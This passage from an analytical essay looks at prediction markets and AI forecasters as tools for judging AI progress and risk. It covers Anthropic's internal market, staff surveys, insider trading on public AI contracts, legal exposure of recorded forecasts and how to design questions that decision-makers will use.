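Real-money exchanges have more trading but worse questions. Schwarz judged that their AI markets would not help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI model settle by Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. He said AI experts don't consider Arena a credible measure. He still thought better AI markets could emerge, since there is clearly demand for them.

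Companies' safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which tests and safeguards a model needs, could give forecasts a formal role. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave them a small role by having staff forecast the chance that further training, or better methods of drawing out a model's abilities, would raise test results before the next full round of testing. This is a good question by the standards of the earlier markets, because the answer arrives within months and bears on whether the current safeguards will be enough until then. But the policy described these forecasts as informal, and a company could meet such a requirement with a conversation among a few researchers.

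### Anthropic's market for decision-makers

In the summer of 2024, Keri Warr, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, announced at Manifold's Manifest conference that Anthropic had launched an internal prediction market, which would have a "focus on decision-makers". Schwarz reported this with some hope. Cowgill had drawn the lesson of focusing on decision-makers from Google's first market.

The Deep View mentioned play-money bets on project deadlines at Anthropic at the end of 2025, which is the latest evidence of the company's market. It is unclear how many employees trade, how accurate the prices are, or whether the market was still running in late 2026. Deadlines are a reasonable subject because managers want to know about them, but they are also where Google's traders did worst and Microsoft's managers felt most undermined.

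An internal market might have tested one of Anthropic's own forecasts. In March 2025 the company told the White House science office that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* pointed out that this was the company's official view and that most employees might not share it. A market could show an executive how many people disagreed without requiring any of them to contradict the chief executive in public.

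In 2026 Anthropic published its employees' expectations about AI, but it collected them with a survey rather than a prediction market. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Zhou (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*, reports that the answers came from 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults.

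The survey doesn't settle whether staff shared the official forecast, since a single Nobel-level discovery by 2030 is a much lower bar. But a survey suits a question like this better than a market. Traders would have to tie up their points until 2030, whereas a survey takes each employee a few minutes, and Anthropic can repeat it every year to track how opinions change. However, employees lose nothing by answering carelessly, and the best-informed have no way to give their answers more weight.

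The gap between staff and public also matters for who should forecast AI risk. Anthropic's employees know more than the public about what its models can do, but they chose to work for a company that expects rapid progress. At Google, new employees were the most optimistic traders. Koch's hand-picked managers had almost no bias, so an AI company might do better to invite some sceptics and outsiders than to open a market to all its employees.

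### Forecasts without a crowd

Schwarz wrote in 2024 that company markets needed either more valuable information or cheaper forecasts, and that AI might supply the cheaper forecasts. AI systems were then nearly as accurate as human crowds. In *A Predictive Revolution?*, slides for the same conference, Morrison (2024) cited an automated system with a Brier score of 0.179, compared with 0.149 for crowds on the same yes/no questions.

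That gap has since largely closed. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute projected that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in late 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. By mid-2026, according to Schwarz, several systems had passed the median superforecaster. His firm, FutureSearch, put AI forecasters into a play-money market in January 2024, and he says they outperformed most human traders even with models that now look weak.

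Cheap automated forecasts avoid several obstacles that earlier markets met. A company of 50 people can use them, whereas a market there might attract no traders. Managers can read them in private, so a bad forecast doesn't embarrass anyone in front of the staff. Nobody has to recruit regular traders or award prizes. An organisation could request forecasts on a thousand possible AI incidents every week, more than any group of employees would agree to make.

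A model working from public news lacks the information that an engineer on a late project has. Averaging many runs of one model helps less than averaging many people, because the runs make many of the same mistakes, as Google employees who sat near each other did. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of 0.8, averaging a hundred runs shrinks the typical error by only about 10%. An AI company that uses its own model to estimate the danger of its models also has a conflict of interest, which a more accurate model won't remove.

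The scores come from questions with known answers, so they don't show whether a system that predicts elections and interest rates better than any human can also predict events in 2060. As forecasts become easier to produce, the main shortage becomes good questions. Schwarz told Collier that Mantic, another AI forecasting company, had announced a contest for writing them.

He thinks most people will skip formal questions and ask a chatbot, which can discuss matters that nobody could settle in a contract, explain its estimate and suggest what to do next. He would expect people to prefer its answer "even if it is less accurate". This is concerning for AI risk, because a fluent explanation can hide the lack of a track record. His prediction about what readers want fits the experience of intelligence agencies, where some officials had little use for a bare probability.

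### Betting on AI companies from the inside

Public contracts on AI companies have become big enough to tempt the companies' employees to trade on inside information. Bets on a single OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in December 2025, according to The Information. That month a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* (2025) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. The traders may have been lucky, and The Deep View doubted that anyone at OpenAI would risk a job for that amount.

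Some employees evidently will bet on confidential information. In early 2026, OpenAI fired an employee who had used its confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. In May, US authorities charged a Google engineer accused of betting on search trends with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*.

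Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* noted that Polymarket and Kalshi had courted people with inside information, arguing that their bets provide a signal. The argument has some force for AI risk, because a company may hide an incident that its engineers know about, and a sudden price rise might be the first warning outsiders get. But encouraging insiders to bet also revives the objection that ended the Policy Analysis Market. An employee who bets on a safety failure profits if it happens, and may be one of the few people who could prevent it.

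Insiders can leak information by trading on a prediction market even when it uses play money and they can't profit financially. In 2023, people who knew that a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI was coming traded on a Manifold market about it, which in effect revealed the news early.

Public prices also make an internal market riskier to run. *When will Anthropic release Claude 5?*, a listing on the site of the cryptocurrency wallet Solflare, showed a 62% chance of a release before 1 July 2026. An Anthropic employee who saw an internal price of 95% on the same question could have expected to make 33 cents on every 62 cents staked. The contract's rules barred anyone with important non-public information from trading, but an internal market creates that information and shows it to everyone who can log in. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, according to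 Intelligize, so the problem Varian described at Google would soon apply there too.

That listing is a good example of how unreliable public AI contracts can be:

| Deadline for the release of Claude 5 | Price |
|---|---|
| Before 1 July 2026 | 62% |
| Before 1 August | 83% |
| Before 1 September | 99% |
| Before 1 October | 88% |
| Before 1 November | 94% |

A model released before September has also been released before November, so the later contracts can't be worth less than 99%. Presumably few people were trading them. The rules also named OpenAI as the source for verifying the outcome, although the model was Anthropic's.

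Newspapers and investors may give such prices too much weight. On 10 October 2026 Polymarket advertised a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors that the figure was too high to ignore because traders had real money at risk. But it didn't mention how much money that was, what counted as a pause or why traders expected one. Only a few people at Anthropic could have known the answer, so the price gave everyone else little more than a rumour.

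### A probability in the files

AI companies also face lawsuits and government subpoenas over safety, and both can force them to hand over internal records. Under an American negligence test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Plaintiffs usually have to argue about the probability, but the records of an internal prediction market would give them an estimate made by the company's own employees.

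Suppose a $3 million safeguard would prevent an accident that does $500 million of damage. If the company's own market put the chance of the accident at 1%, the expected damage was $5 million, and leaving out the safeguard looks careless. If the market put it at 0.2%, the expected damage was $1 million, and the forecast helps the company's defence. A company that thinks its risks are small might therefore want the forecast on record.

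Play-money prices are least reliable near zero. A few careless bets can hold a price at 1% or 5% when hardly anyone believes it, and a court may take that price for the company's considered opinion. Lawyers would be giving their client sensible advice if they recommended closing the market or never opening it, but everyone else would lose a warning. Senior managers at four unnamed companies closed or limited their markets after bad forecasts about ordinary projects, when much less was at stake.

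Candour about safety was already difficult. After OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers in 2026, Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. An outside body could run the forecasts and publish them, so that a company couldn't close the market when it disliked the price. But outsiders lack the inside knowledge that made company markets useful, and a company that fears lawsuits is unlikely to let its engineers trade on an outside market. A legislature could protect safety forecasts from use in court, but people harmed by the company would then be unable to use them as evidence.

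### Building a forecast that somebody uses

Since so few past forecasts changed a decision, an organisation that wants forecasts about AI risk should start with the decision it wants them to inform. Google's Gleangen was open to everyone but had no particular intended user. The executives who acted on a Prophit price, by contrast, were responsible for the late hire it concerned. An AI company could name the person who approves a model's release as the user, and ask that person which uncertain fact would change their decision.

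It also helps to fix the response in advance, because managers can always find a reason to discount a forecast they dislike. But a fixed rule can give traders a reason to hide what they know. Suppose a release committee will postpone a model if traders put the chance of a serious misuse incident within 90 days of release above 20%, and the market refunds all stakes if the release is postponed. The price is 15%, but an engineer has good evidence that the chance is 60%. If she buys until the price passes 20%, the committee postpones the release, and she gets her stake back but earns nothing for the warning. If she stops at 19%, the release goes ahead, and she will probably profit from an incident she could have prevented.

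The organisers can avoid this by choosing an event whose outcome will be known whatever the committee decides. For example, they could ask whether outside testers will get past the model's safeguards in a two-week trial before the release. The engineer is then paid for being right even if the committee postpones the release because of her. The people who bet against Google's late hire did not have this protection.

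Questions about rivals and outside events cause less trouble inside a company than questions about its own work. Koch's market covered such events and lasted for years, and Google's language-model contest would have been more useful to executives if it had asked about OpenAI. An AI company could ask when a competitor will match its best model, whether a regulator will demand tests, or whether outside researchers will report a new way of misusing AI agents. A forecast that a rival will need its safety systems in March embarrasses nobody and creates no record of the company's negligence. Such forecasts could also do harm, since managers who expect a rival to launch in March may cut their own testing short.

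Finally, somebody has to fund a prediction market while its questions stay open. Neither the classified intelligence market nor Google's first market had a permanent owner. A five-year question about AI needs five years of funding and someone to rule on the answer at the end, so an organisation that can promise only a year's budget should ask questions that settle within a year.

### Warnings and briefings instead

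Story's case against internal forecasting contests in *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments* looks stronger for AI risk than for car sales, because the worst AI accident may be one that nobody has thought to ask about. He also puts the cost at six figures or more, which an organisation could instead spend on a researcher to look for unfamiliar dangers.

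He compares forecasting contests to wrestling at the ancient Olympics. A champion wrestler would probably be useful in battle, but not if he first put down his sword and took off his armour. On this view, an organisation should use contests to find people with good judgment, then ask them for written advice. The Swift Centre's panel picks its own subquestions and explains its reasoning, emphasising what would follow if certain events occurred.

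A written warning also has the advantage of giving reasons. An engineer can't tell from a market price of 8% on an accident which component to fix. The American intelligence reports often helped experienced readers make better forecasts than those in the reports.

Good writing can persuade people of false things. Yagudin and colleagues speculated that widespread markets would make it harder for eloquent people with no good track record or money at stake to manufacture a consensus. Story accepts that contests are valuable where people have strong reasons to mislead others or where emotions run high. Both conditions seem to hold for AI risk, since companies have products to sell and many of their critics are frightened.

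A market price alone can also change a reader's mind. In 2026, market prices more or less convinced the writer of Astral Codex Ten that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would barely harm the company, a view he would not otherwise have considered. However, he has followed prediction markets for years, unlike the officials who ignored the classified market.

In Mandel's reanalysis, experienced analysts who wrote down their own percentages did almost as well as the classified market, at least by Brier score. An AI company that already commissions safety briefings could easily add forecasts to them. It could ask each author to estimate the probability of two or three events that will be settled within the year, and record the results. After a few years, the person who decides on releases would know whose warnings had tended to come true, without the company having to run a market.
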